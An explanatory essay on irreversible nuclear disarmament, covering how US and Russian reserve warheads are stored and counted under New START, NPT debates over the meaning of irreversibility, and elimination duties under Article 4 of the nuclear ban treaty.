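# Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament and Reserve Warheads

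## What an arms cut leaves behind in storage

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction and eventual elimination of nuclear weapons by the states that hold them. At the start of 2026, nine states held about 12,187 of them, according to *World nuclear forces*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia own roughly 86 percent. Both have far fewer than they once did. The American stockpile fell from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 by September 2023.

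A state can shrink its arsenal by dismantling warheads, or by taking them off their missiles and keeping them in working order in a bunker. Either method satisfies most arms treaties, but a later government can put the stored warheads back on missiles. Specialists use the word "irreversibility" for how costly, slow, difficult and detectable it would be to undo a disarmament step. Irreversibility depends heavily on where warheads go after they come off their missiles.

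A nuclear force includes warheads and the delivery vehicles that carry them to their targets. A warhead is the explosive device, and the term here includes those that American officials call bombs. Its first stage, the primary, has a hollow plutonium core, called a pit, surrounded by conventional explosives. The explosives crush the pit, and the energy released then sets off a second stage, which may contain uranium, lithium and other materials. The delivery vehicle is a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), or a heavy bomber.

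An arms cut also leaves behind the production complex, the laboratories and factories that design, build, maintain and dismantle warheads. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the American complex as eight government-owned sites run by contractors. The Pantex Plant in Texas assembles warheads and takes them apart, Y-12 in Tennessee handles the uranium parts, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina supplies tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the primary's explosion. The Department of Defense operates the missiles, submarines and aircraft, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the warheads. The country stopped producing new warheads in 1991 and has since refurbished old ones, but Williams (2026), testifying to Congress for the NNSA, described the agency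 as now "an organization focused on weapons production".

### The life of one warhead

The American system is the easiest to follow because the government has published so much about it. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, sorts every warhead in the stockpile into one of six readiness states, three active and three inactive.

A warhead on a missile in a silo is "active ready", which means it is available for war plans and has all its parts in place. About half of its tritium decays every twelve years, and its neutron generators and batteries also have short lives, so technicians replace them all on a schedule that they keep for each warhead by serial number.

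Suppose the government decides that the missile should carry fewer warheads. A crew takes this one off and moves it to storage, where it becomes "active hedge". It still has its tritium, and technicians still service it. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, sets how quickly the warhead must be ready to go back on a missile. The Department says it holds the warhead to cover a technical failure among the deployed warheads, or to add to them if relations with a rival worsen.

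If the warhead moves into the inactive stockpile, technicians remove the tritium and return it to a national store. They may leave other short-lived parts unreplaced until somebody wants the warhead back. It will typically sit at a depot, away from any operational base. But "inactive" is a looser word than it sounds. An "inactive hedge" warhead receives the same design updates as the deployed ones, and it too has a timeline for its return. Only the "inactive reserve" misses out on updates, and the Department keeps those warheads as long-term insurance against technical trouble. (The two remaining states cover warheads passing through maintenance and testing.)

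The next step is retirement. The president sets stockpile quantities every year, and a warhead retired under that plan is no longer counted in the stockpile and passes into the custody of the Department of Energy. Retirement at first mainly changes how the warhead is counted, and the warhead stays intact, possibly for a long time. Many retired warheads are stored in an underground complex at Kirtland Air Force Base, south of Albuquerque, which holds more nuclear weapons than any other American site.

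Retired warheads stay in storage because dismantlement is slow. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, the annual Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 1,342 are waiting to be dismantled. The United States took apart more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s, but only 69 in 2023. At the 2023 rate, clearing the present queue would take about nineteen years, not counting the several hundred more warheads due for retirement by 2030. Dismantling 400 warheads of one type, the W84, took about fifteen years. The Department of Energy attributes the pace to the complexity of the weapons, the availability of qualified staff and facilities, and policy and legal requirements.

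Finally, workers at Pantex separate the warhead into its components. They store the pit, scrap some parts, and send others for reuse, testing or further disassembly. The Department of Energy (2025) describes the work as "recovering critical components and materials" for the NNSA's own missions. Kristensen and colleagues point out, for example, that the new B61-12 and B61-13 bombs use modified versions of the nuclear packages from older B61 models. Some disassembled warheads also return to the stockpile. Many weapons in the current stockpile went through the Pantex queue as test samples, and workers there took them apart, examined the pieces and put them back together.

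A government might claim to have given up a warhead at any of several stages. Removing it from the missile is the earliest and the easiest to reverse. Dismantling it goes much further, but the plutonium core still remains.

### What the treaties count

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, put a number only on the first stage of that life. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it expired in February 2026. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, to give part of its formal title, set three limits for each side, to apply from seven years after its entry into force:

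- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together (a launcher being the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile)

The treaty's counting rules matter as much as its limits. Article II lists "ICBM warheads, SLBM warheads, and heavy bomber nuclear armaments" among the things each party must reduce, but the counting rules in Article III leave out warheads stored in depots. For missiles, the count is the number of re-entry vehicles (the heat-resistant casings in which warheads fall back through the atmosphere) mounted on deployed missiles. Each deployed bomber counts as one warhead, however many it can carry.

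Negotiators count this way mainly because they want limits they can check. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and sit at known bases, where satellites can photograph them. Article X of New START therefore forbids each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation, or to hide things from them. Satellites can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so Article XI let inspectors visit missile, submarine and air bases to confirm the declared number. Stored warheads are much harder to count. They are small and sit in closed bunkers, and counting them would mean letting a rival's inspectors into some of the most secret buildings a country has. The treaty's inspections of non-deployed arms covered missiles, launchers and bombers, and gave neither side a count of the other's stored warheads.

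A limit on deployed weapons also restrains what a country could fire in a sudden attack, because someone must first mount a stored warhead on a missile or load it on an aircraft.

The rule for counting bomber weapons shows how much a treaty's limits depend on the inspections its parties will accept. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which New START replaced, limited "operationally deployed" warheads, and the United States took that to include bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases. It therefore moved large numbers of them to central storage, which lowered its count, the Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported. New START instead counted each nuclear-armed bomber as one warhead, wherever the weapons were stored. A base with 22 nuclear-armed B-52s counted as 22 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds. According to US officials cited by the Federation, Washington had wanted to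 count the actual number of bomber weapons, but Moscow refused because it wanted to avoid the inspections.

The headline reductions are hard to interpret because the treaties count warheads differently. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) put the new warhead limit 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's and 74 percent below that of the first START treaty of 1991. Those percentages are correct for the limits, but part of the 30 percent could come from the change in definition without anyone moving a warhead, since a weapon in a bomber-base bunker counted under the American reading of the Moscow Treaty but not under New START.

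Suppose a missile has room for three warheads and carries three. It adds three to the count of deployed warheads, one to the count of deployed delivery vehicles and, with its silo, one to the count of launchers. If the country moves two of the warheads to a depot, the warhead count falls to one. An inspector who looks under the nose cone will find one warhead, which verifies the cut for the purposes of the treaty. The other two counts don't change. The country still owns all three warheads, and the missile still has room for the two in storage. If the country does the same with a hundred missiles, it cuts its deployed warheads by 200 without destroying any.

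The United States did something close to this with its land-based missiles, the Minuteman IIIs, which were designed to carry up to three warheads each but were limited to one under New START. On March 3, 2026, a month after the treaty expired, a Minuteman III flew from California to the Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific with two, according to *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a digest by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico that cites the trade publication Exchange Monitor. One test flight is not a deployment, but it suggests that the empty warhead positions are still usable.

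### How many warheads each side holds

The most widely used public figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, whose team writes the Bulletin's surveys. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for Russia as of March 2026, and the team's American figures are from February. In the table, "strategic" warheads are for long-range missiles and bombers, and "non-strategic" warheads are for shorter-range weapons.

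| Estimated warheads, early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Stored | 1,930 | 2,604 (810 strategic, 1,794 non-strategic) |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

More than half of each stockpile is in storage, but the two reserves differ somewhat. Kristensen and colleagues call the 1,930 stored American warheads a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises. Most of Russia's stored warheads belong to shorter-range weapons, and Russia is thought to keep these in central depots routinely rather than because of a treaty cut. Russia's 810 stored strategic warheads are more like the American hedge. The deployed rows also differ slightly, since the American figure includes about 100 tactical bombs at air bases in Europe and the Russian figure is entirely strategic.

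Every number in the table is an estimate; official figures are fewer and older. The US government declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023 and 1,419 warheads under New START's rules as of March 1, 2023. Russia last declared 1,549 warheads under the treaty, as of September 1, 2022, and suspended its participation in February 2023. Neither country's treaty declarations included its reserve. Subtracting deployed warheads from the declared stockpile gives an approximate figure for the US reserve, but the same calculation isn't possible for Russia because it has not declared a stockpile total.

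Official and estimated figures for deployed weapons also measure different things. Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons stored at bomber bases, about 300 in the American case, because crews could load them quickly, whereas the treaty counted one per bomber. Subtracting their estimate of 1,370 warheads on American long-range missiles from the official 1,419 leaves 49 for bombers. The two figures are three years apart, so this is only a rough check on how many bomber weapons the treaty count left out.

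Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for the United States are quite reliable. The government's 2023 figure was only 40 warheads above the one they had published. Their Russian estimates are less certain, and they have little confidence in the non-strategic ones in particular. In March 2026 US Strategic Command put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them strategic and up to 2,000 for shorter-range forces. This was the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. But it is still one government's estimate of another's secrets, and Kristensen and colleagues raised their non-strategic figure in response to it, so the closeness of their 4,400 total to the 4,600 is weak confirmation. The tables in the SIPRI yearbook are not a further check because they summarise the same team's work.

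New START's preamble commits the United States and Russia to their obligations under Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires members to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith. NPT members have since called for disarmament to be irreversible, but the two countries, which own most of the world's warheads, have built their arsenals so that they can reverse their cuts.

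## What NPT states mean by irreversible disarmament

The text of the NPT does not mention irreversibility. The idea came from American and Soviet negotiators, who worked out in the last years of the Cold War how to destroy missiles so that nobody could put them back into service. Washington and Moscow then applied it to the fissile material in warheads (plutonium and highly enriched uranium). In 1994 they set up a joint working group, which defined irreversibility to mean that material declared excess to military needs was "not being used to build new nuclear weapons" (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, 2025). The two governments planned to turn the uranium into reactor fuel and to monitor the plutonium pits in storage.

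This definition is clear, but it only covers material that a government has already said it doesn't need. Governments say they need their reserve warheads, so the United States could meet the 1994 standard in full and still keep every warhead in its hedge.

NPT members adopted a broader and vaguer principle. They hold a review conference roughly every five years, which can adopt a final document only by consensus. Irreversibility came up at the 1995 conference in connection with arms control, and in 2000 the members agreed on 13 "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause. Step 5 is a single line that applies "the principle of irreversibility" to nuclear disarmament and related arms reductions, without explaining how to do so. In 2010 the members agreed on a 64-point action plan. In Action 2, they all "commit to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability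 and transparency" when they carry out their treaty obligations.

Actions 16 and 17 of the same plan return to the narrower idea of 1994. They encourage the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to declare surplus fissile material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They also encourage all members to support legally binding checks that the material has left military use for good. Each nuclear-weapon state decides what is surplus. The plan's most specific language on irreversibility therefore doesn't cover reserve warheads, which fall only under the general promise in Action 2.

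Eleven years later, Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty* (2021), a working paper for the next review conference, went through the official record and found no common definition. Very few states had reported any detail of how they applied the principle. The nuclear-weapon states mostly used the word for things other than their own warheads:

- The United States used it twice in its 2015 report, once about a briefing it had given with Russia and once about North Korea.
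- Russia used it once in 2015, when it offered irreversible reductions "considering the strategic situation".
- China, in 2019, asked it of the states with the largest arsenals.
- The United Kingdom, also in 2019, used it about verification and about North Korea.
- France had the most to show. It used the word for its dismantled Pacific test site and for the plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, which had made its fissile material and which it expected to spend €6 billion taking apart.

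The American and Russian reports of 2015 also described in detail how the two countries were disposing of weapons uranium and plutonium. Oddly, neither country used the word "irreversible" there, though this disposal is about as irreversible as anything either has done.

### What the 2026 conference did

Norway and the United Kingdom wanted members to specify what the principle means. They paid for research, and Wilton Park, a British conference centre, held four meetings of officials and outside experts between 2022 and 2025. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) gives the short-term goal as a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* shows that by the last meeting the organisers also hoped to get the subject into the conference's outcome.

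The initiative gained supporters. In 2023 Norway spoke for four states, including itself, in a speech the UK government published as *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. Thirty states backed Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* in 2025. At the 2026 conference, Norway delivered a new statement with the same title on behalf of 39 states. The United Kingdom was the only nuclear-weapon state among them.

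The 39 states described irreversibility as a spectrum of legal, economic, social, political and technical measures that together make it as hard as possible to rebuild nuclear forces. They asked the conference only to reaffirm the principle, encourage states to exchange information on how they apply it, and set aside time for it before the next conference. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists a working paper on irreversibility from multiple states, presumably the one planned at Wilton Park, dated 21 May, the day before the conference ended.

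The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, although its president had put forward four versions of a draft, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that a major reason for the failure was a line saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. This was the third review conference in a row to fail, so the text from 2010 is still the most recent one that all members have agreed on.

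The conference broke down mainly over Iran, so its failure is little evidence of whether members reject irreversibility. The drafts are better evidence. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Tariq Rauf (2026), a critic of all five nuclear-weapon states, compared the late drafts line by line and found that they no longer "reaffirmed" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 and only "recalled" them. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, noted that the third revision also dropped a call for Washington and Moscow to keep voluntarily to New START's limits. Even a successful conference might well have left the principle of irreversibility weaker than it was in 2010.

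### Competing meanings

The strictest reading treats irreversibility as a physical condition, met when a state's weapons material is gone or is in a form from which nobody could recover it. The IAEA has long used a similar standard, under which it can stop monitoring nuclear material once that material is "practically irrecoverable", but it has never formally defined the phrase. Mayhew and colleagues recount that consultants tried in 1989 but could not settle what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice. Two IAEA staff members proposed technical criteria in 1991 but conceded that no universal set would work, because nuclear waste comes in too many forms and concentrations. So even a physical standard seems to depend on a judgement about how much trouble somebody would take to recover the material.

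David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo of VERTIC, a London research group, began with that judgement. Their 2011 study for the Swiss government placed five possible end states for disarmament on a spectrum, according to how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) describes the two extremes. At the end where rearming would be easiest, a state has dismantled all its nuclear explosive devices but kept everything else, including warhead components. At the other end, it has given up its weapons and every means of producing them.

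Mayhew and colleagues use the VERTIC end states and assess the individual steps a state could take along the way. It could start by taking warheads off their delivery vehicles and letting others monitor the stored warheads and pits. It could then destroy the pits, stop making new ones and disable the factories. Next, it could dispose of the fissile material, close the military enrichment plants and stop investing in the weapons laboratories. Finally, it could destroy every plant that can produce highly enriched uranium or separate plutonium.

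Ritchie would extend the most irreversible end of the scale further, to include giving up nuclear power stations and nuclear-powered submarines, because a country that has them has a head start if it decides to rearm. Disarmament of that kind would take away the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which the NPT guarantees its members.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), in which states with and without nuclear weapons study how to verify disarmament, proposed a more practical test in a 2018 discussion paper. It judged a disarmament step by how costly, difficult and slow it would be to reverse, and how likely others would be to detect the reversal. A step that does well enough on these criteria has "adequate irreversibility", rather than total irreversibility, which no state can achieve.

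Rebuilding time and detection matter most in combination. Suppose a country would need two years to rebuild its weapons, and its neighbours would notice after two months. They would have 22 months to protest, impose sanctions or arm themselves. If they would notice only after 23 months, the same two-year delay leaves them only one month. VERTIC warned against conflating verification with irreversibility, though, because good verification does not guarantee that disarmament is irreversible. A rival's inspectors could watch a bunker full of intact warheads around the clock, and the owner could still remove the warheads in an afternoon.

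Ritchie's own approach is the broadest. He borrows from the sociology of technology, where scholars study railways or power grids as systems of people, organisations and ideas as well as equipment. He argues that a nuclear weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding it, recruiting and training staff, refurbishing warheads, testing missiles and persuading each new set of politicians that it is worth the money. If that work stops, the system deteriorates and gets steadily harder to rebuild. Disarmament becomes more irreversible as a society "unmakes" the system, which means losing the materials, the skills, the institutions and the shared belief that the weapons are valuable.

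This leads Ritchie to separate a state's capacity to rearm from its intent to do so. The other definitions are mostly about capacity. Ritchie thinks that changing intent is at least as important, since a state that is determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, will probably manage it. Full irreversibility is for him an ideal that sets a direction and can never be reached. He admits that the argument is speculative, because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed. (South Africa, which built and dismantled a small arsenal, comes closest.)

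Ritchie's main example, the American nuclear weapons complex after the Cold War, can be read either way. Much of the country's ability to make new warheads decayed after 1991, and the complex is now returning to production slowly and at great expense. Decades of decline made reversal hard but not impossible, as he would predict, and nobody in Washington had stopped believing that the country needs nuclear weapons.

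### A stored warhead, a converted bomber and a destroyed missile

Under all of these definitions, moving a warhead from a missile to a bunker is not irreversible disarmament. It falls below the bottom of the VERTIC scale, which starts at dismantlement. It does badly on the IPNDV criteria of cost and difficulty, because the owner can put the warhead back without new plutonium or a factory. Detection is also doubtful, because the right to look under a missile's nose cone ended with New START. In Ritchie's terms, the capacity is intact and the intent is public policy. Norway and the United Kingdom report that many NPT members take the same view. They quote a 2015 paper by the Non-Aligned states, the NPT's largest group of members: "reductions in deployments and in operational status cannot substitute for irreversible cuts".

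A reserve warhead without its tritium or latest design updates would take longer to return to service than one that technicians keep fully serviced, so a government could make its reserve somewhat less reversible without dismantling any warheads.

Converting a bomber to conventional use is harder to classify. Crews remove or disable the equipment it needs to carry nuclear weapons, and the aircraft keeps flying. The 1994 definition doesn't apply because no fissile material is involved. A state at the bottom of the VERTIC scale could keep all of its bombers. Only the IPNDV criteria help much, and the result depends on which parts crews removed, how long refitting them would take, and whether an inspector could tell. Russia has disputed American conversions on such grounds.

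Mayhew and colleagues point out that almost every delivery vehicle today can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so it is unrealistic to expect states to scrap them all. How thoroughly a state converts its bombers to conventional use matters a great deal if it still has a few hundred warheads in storage, but hardly at all if it has destroyed them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than either of these. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. As in other arms treaties, the obligation applied to the delivery vehicles, so crews could remove the warheads before destroying the missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and withdrew.

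The cuts were physically irreversible, since nobody could reassemble a missile that had been burned or crushed. But both countries kept their missile industries, which went on making other types, so either could design a replacement, and in time the intent to do so returned. Norway and the United Kingdom drew a similar distinction in 2021 between irreversible steps towards disarmament and an irreversible world without nuclear weapons, and noted that the first does not necessarily lead to the second.

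In *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, Mayhew and Sokov emphasize that inspections under the INF Treaty lasted only 13 years. The treaty then continued without verification, and Washington and Moscow failed to use the commission they had created to settle disputes. Mayhew and Sokov conclude that letting verification lapse may be risky. That sounds right as a general rule, but the INF Treaty is only moderate evidence for it. Washington detected what it took to be a violation years before it withdrew, without any inspectors in place. Detection seems to have worked, but it did not bring the treaty back into force between the two countries.

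### The case that irreversible cuts are already owed

Many states without nuclear weapons see no need to wait for a better definition of irreversibility. The most persistent of them include the Non-Aligned group and the New Agenda Coalition, a smaller group including Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa. They argue first from what the nuclear-weapon states have agreed to. The 2000 conference presented the 13 steps as a way to implement Article VI, which is legally binding. In 2010 all members committed themselves to "apply" irreversibility, without making this conditional on the state of the world. The five nuclear-weapon states also jointly told the 2010 conference that they had a continuing responsibility to take "concrete and credible steps towards irreversible disarmament".

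Nuclear-weapon states voluntarily place some civilian material under IAEA safeguards, but their agreements let them take it out again. The Coalition objected in 2012 that material which a state had declared excess could "still be withdrawn from safeguards and used in the development of nuclear weapons". It wants the submission of such material to be irrevocable. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose members include the American allies Japan, Germany and Australia, also told a 2013 meeting that these withdrawal rights were inconsistent with Action 2.

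Fairness is also part of the argument. States without nuclear weapons gave up the option of acquiring them when they joined the NPT. As Rauf explains the Non-Aligned position, they did not make this conditional on the great powers feeling safe enough to disarm. The nuclear-weapon states also seem to apply a strict meaning of "irreversible" to other countries. The United States and the United Kingdom have both called for the "irreversible denuclearization" of North Korea, and neither would accept storing North Korean warheads in a depot as meeting that demand.

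This case is weakest on legal force. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge that members disagree about whether the 2000 and 2010 documents are legally binding. Article VI is binding, but it does not mention irreversibility. Russia's 2015 report tied its reductions to the strategic situation, a condition that Action 2 leaves out. American officials have lately moved further from the commitment. Rauf quotes the closing American statement of 2026: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". The political commitment is much harder to dismiss than the legal one, because the five governments made it repeatedly and in their own words.

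### Ford and other sceptics

Christopher Ford ran non-proliferation policy at the State Department during the first Trump administration. He presented his objections at a Wilton Park workshop and published them in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (Ford 2024). He considers the term “irreversibility” dishonest because a country that has built nuclear weapons once can build them again, and more easily, since everyone now knows it can be done. He argues that it makes no moral sense to demand the impossible.

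Ford also doubts that irreversibility would be good even if states could achieve it. States acquire nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, sometimes with reason, and a state that gave up any chance of rearming could find itself helpless against an aggressor. He thinks much of the disarmament so far happened because it could be reversed. He says the United States would have cut its deployed forces more slowly after the Cold War if it had not had a reserve to fall back on. He also fears that the United States let its warhead factories shrink too far, and that this has encouraged Russia and China to build up their forces because they know it would struggle to keep pace.

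Hardly anyone in this debate disagrees with Ford's first objection, that disarmament can never be truly irreversible. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in 2021 that total irreversibility is difficult, "if not impossible", to achieve. The IPNDV and Ritchie start from the same premise, and the 39 states conceded in 2026 that "nothing is ever truly irreversible". Ford grants that it is interesting to ask how hard, slow and expensive rearmament would be, but he thinks the word "irreversibility" doesn't allow for an answer in degrees. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't undermine the IPNDV criteria. Ford needs something like those criteria himself, because he says both that irreversibility is a fiction and that the American complex suffers from "a high degree" of it, which can both be true only if irreversibility comes in degrees.

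Ford's second objection is more serious because it concerns whether reserves make states safer and cuts easier. He offers little evidence for either historical claim. He says that American reductions "surely" would have been slower, and he presents his account of Russian and Chinese motives as a guess. But his opponents can't refute him by pointing to Action 2, because a promise to disarm irreversibly doesn't show that doing so would be wise in a given year.

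The two sides disagree less about politics than they seem to. Ford notes that Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions as they moved from military rule to democracy, and that South Africa disarmed as apartheid ended. He thinks advocates of irreversibility should start with the rivalries that make states want nuclear weapons. Ritchie similarly emphasizes intent, and Mayhew and colleagues think that removing the motive to rearm is perhaps the hardest part of making disarmament irreversible. They differ from Ford mainly in thinking that work on verification and definitions is worthwhile in the meantime.

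Other sceptics want faster disarmament and think irreversibility hinders it. Johann Kellerman, in a paper for the 2023 Wilton Park meeting, questioned whether the search for a shared definition was diverting energy from disarmament. John Gower and Christine Parthemore argued in 2021 that the principle "restricts progress to what can be agreed by the P5", the five nuclear-weapon states. These sceptics worry that if every cut has to be irreversible, a government willing to take warheads off alert or move them to storage might be told that this isn't enough, or might use the lack of a shared definition as a reason to do nothing.

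The 39 states said in 2026 that understanding irreversibility is "not a pre-requisite" for starting disarmament or for keeping existing commitments. Alice Spilman had gone further in a 2023 essay, arguing that a single detailed vision of a disarmed world is neither necessary nor possible, and that states may find the concept of irreversibility easier to use without one.

Some evidence supports Kellerman. Five years of papers and meetings have produced more supporters but no agreed text. Ritchie, whose research the British and Norwegian governments partly funded, accepts as valid the criticism that Britain may be making a show of disarmament instead of disarming, and Britain has been raising the ceiling on its stockpile. It is harder to show that the effort did any harm. The nuclear-weapon states were all modernising their forces for their own reasons, and there is no sign that any of them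 was offering a reversible cut in 2026 that the debate over irreversibility delayed.

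## Verified elimination under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW, 2017) makes irreversibility a legal duty, whereas the NPT's members promised to apply it but never wrote it into their treaty. Article 1 forbids members to develop, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". Article 4 requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its whole weapons programme irreversibly, with outside verification. The ban covers stored warheads as well as deployed ones, so a state can't comply while keeping warheads in reserve, even if it deploys none.

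The treaty came into force in January 2021. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes. No state has yet had to carry out Article 4, so this section relies on the article's wording and on members' decisions since the treaty took effect.

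### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of Article 4 covers a state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted, and eliminated them before joining. Such a state has no deadline for elimination because the work is already done. It must let an international authority verify that the elimination is irreversible, and it must open talks within 180 days on a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, to take effect within 18 months. The agreement must give credible assurance that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use and that the country has no undeclared material. This route lets a government disarm at its own pace without outside monitoring. Inspectors would then have to work out from records and leftover material how many warheads there had been and whether any were missing.

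The second and third paragraphs are for a state that joins while it is still armed. Together with the declaration that Article 2 requires of every new member, they set this sequence:

1. The state declares within 30 days that it has nuclear weapons. The treaty does not require it to give a number.
2. It immediately removes the weapons from "operational status".
3. Within 60 days it submits a legally binding plan, with dates, for the verified and irreversible elimination of its programme. The plan must cover all weapons-related facilities, which the state may either eliminate or irreversibly convert.
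4. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, which sends it to the next conference of members for approval.
5. It destroys the weapons as soon as possible, and no later than a fixed deadline.
6. By the time it completes the plan, it opens talks on an IAEA safeguards agreement, which must take effect within 18 months. It then makes a final declaration that it has met its obligations.

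The state has to report its progress to every conference of members, and under Article 9 it should pay for the destruction and the verification.

The treaty left the deadline for elimination to the first meeting of its members, held in Vienna in June 2022. The United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022) records a limit of ten years. Members may extend it by up to five years, but only to overcome "unexpected difficulties" and for no longer than the disarming state strictly needs. That state must explain what went wrong and submit a new plan that addresses it. Kuett and Mian (2019), who studied the question mainly for the American and Russian arsenals, had suggested the same ten-year limit with a possible extension of ten more years.

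Neither the treaty nor the 2022 decision makes clear when the ten years start. If they start when a state joins, approval of its plan might take two of those years, because members normally meet every two years.

The fourth paragraph requires states that host another country's weapons to have them removed within 90 days. Kuett (2022) argued that every current host could manage this, because the weapons are already sent home regularly for maintenance and the aircraft and trained crews exist. He saw no need for an extension, and the 2022 decision provides none. If the European hosts joined the TPNW, the roughly 100 American bombs on their bases would go back to the United States, which could legally add them to its reserve instead of destroying them. The treaty also gives the international authority no role in checking the removal, and the host only has to declare that the weapons have gone.

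### What the treaty leaves undefined

The fifth paragraph deals with progress reports. The sixth requires members to designate the "competent international authority" that will negotiate plans and verify elimination. It does not specify whether this should be the IAEA, a new organisation or several bodies together. If an armed state joins before members have designated an authority, the UN Secretary-General must call an emergency meeting.

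The treaty has no article of definitions, so several key words in Article 4 are open to dispute. "Destroy" could mean taking a warhead apart, but workers at Pantex have taken warheads apart and reassembled them. A pit in storage is not obviously a nuclear weapon. It would presumably count as part of the "nuclear-weapon programme", but the treaty doesn't define that term either, and it never mentions pits or says what should happen to the plutonium in them.

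Facilities are just as hard. A weapons laboratory could switch to civilian physics and keep its staff, its computers and much of its equipment. An enrichment plant could switch from weapons uranium to reactor fuel, but similar machines can make both. The treaty calls for "irreversible conversion" but offers no test for it, and it does not ban civil enrichment or the separation of plutonium from spent fuel. Its preamble protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, much as the NPT does. A former nuclear power could therefore meet every requirement of Article 4 and still have the means to make weapons material, even under IAEA inspection. This falls well short of the disarmament that Ritchie describes at the far end of his scale.

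In 2022, members set up an informal working group on Article 4, led by Mexico and New Zealand, to prepare for choosing an authority. They also created a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 experts. The 2022 action plan called for "further reflection" before members chose an authority, and it asked the working group's participants to develop the general idea into a specific mandate. Malaysia and New Zealand had taken over as chairs by the time the working group reported in March 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Third Meeting of States Parties*.

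The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group's remit is wider than elimination, and its *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025) also covers the state of the world's arsenals and the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. One recommendation in Nuclear Ban Daily (2025) is that members should develop their own ability to analyse nuclear forces, perhaps through regional groups or a new UN study, since the last such study dates from 1991. This has some bearing on Article 4, because an authority can't verify that a state has destroyed all its warheads without a good idea of how many it had.

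The treaty's First Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding, and was due to run until 4 December. Participants were to negotiate an action plan for the next five years. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that members stressed the need to advance a verification mechanism.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, an older draft written by a group of lawyers, scientists and physicians, is more specific than the TPNW. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted it to the United Nations in 2007. It sets out five phases over fifteen years. States would take their weapons off alert, withdraw them from deployment, separate warheads from delivery vehicles, disable the warheads by removing and disfiguring their pits, and finally put the fissile material under international control. The Model Convention requires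 less of an armed state in two respects. It allows fifteen years by default, while the TPNW allows that long only if a state has difficulty, and it has the nuclear powers disarm together, so none would have to go first. It is stricter in other respects, because it would ban the production of weapons-usable material and make states destroy or convert their delivery vehicles, which the TPNW doesn't mention.

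### If the United States joined

The American arsenal is a useful example because its numbers are fairly well known. The United States would have to destroy all of its estimated 5,042 warheads, including the retired ones. If the ten years began on the day it joined, and two passed before members approved its plan, it would have eight years to destroy them, or about 630 a year.

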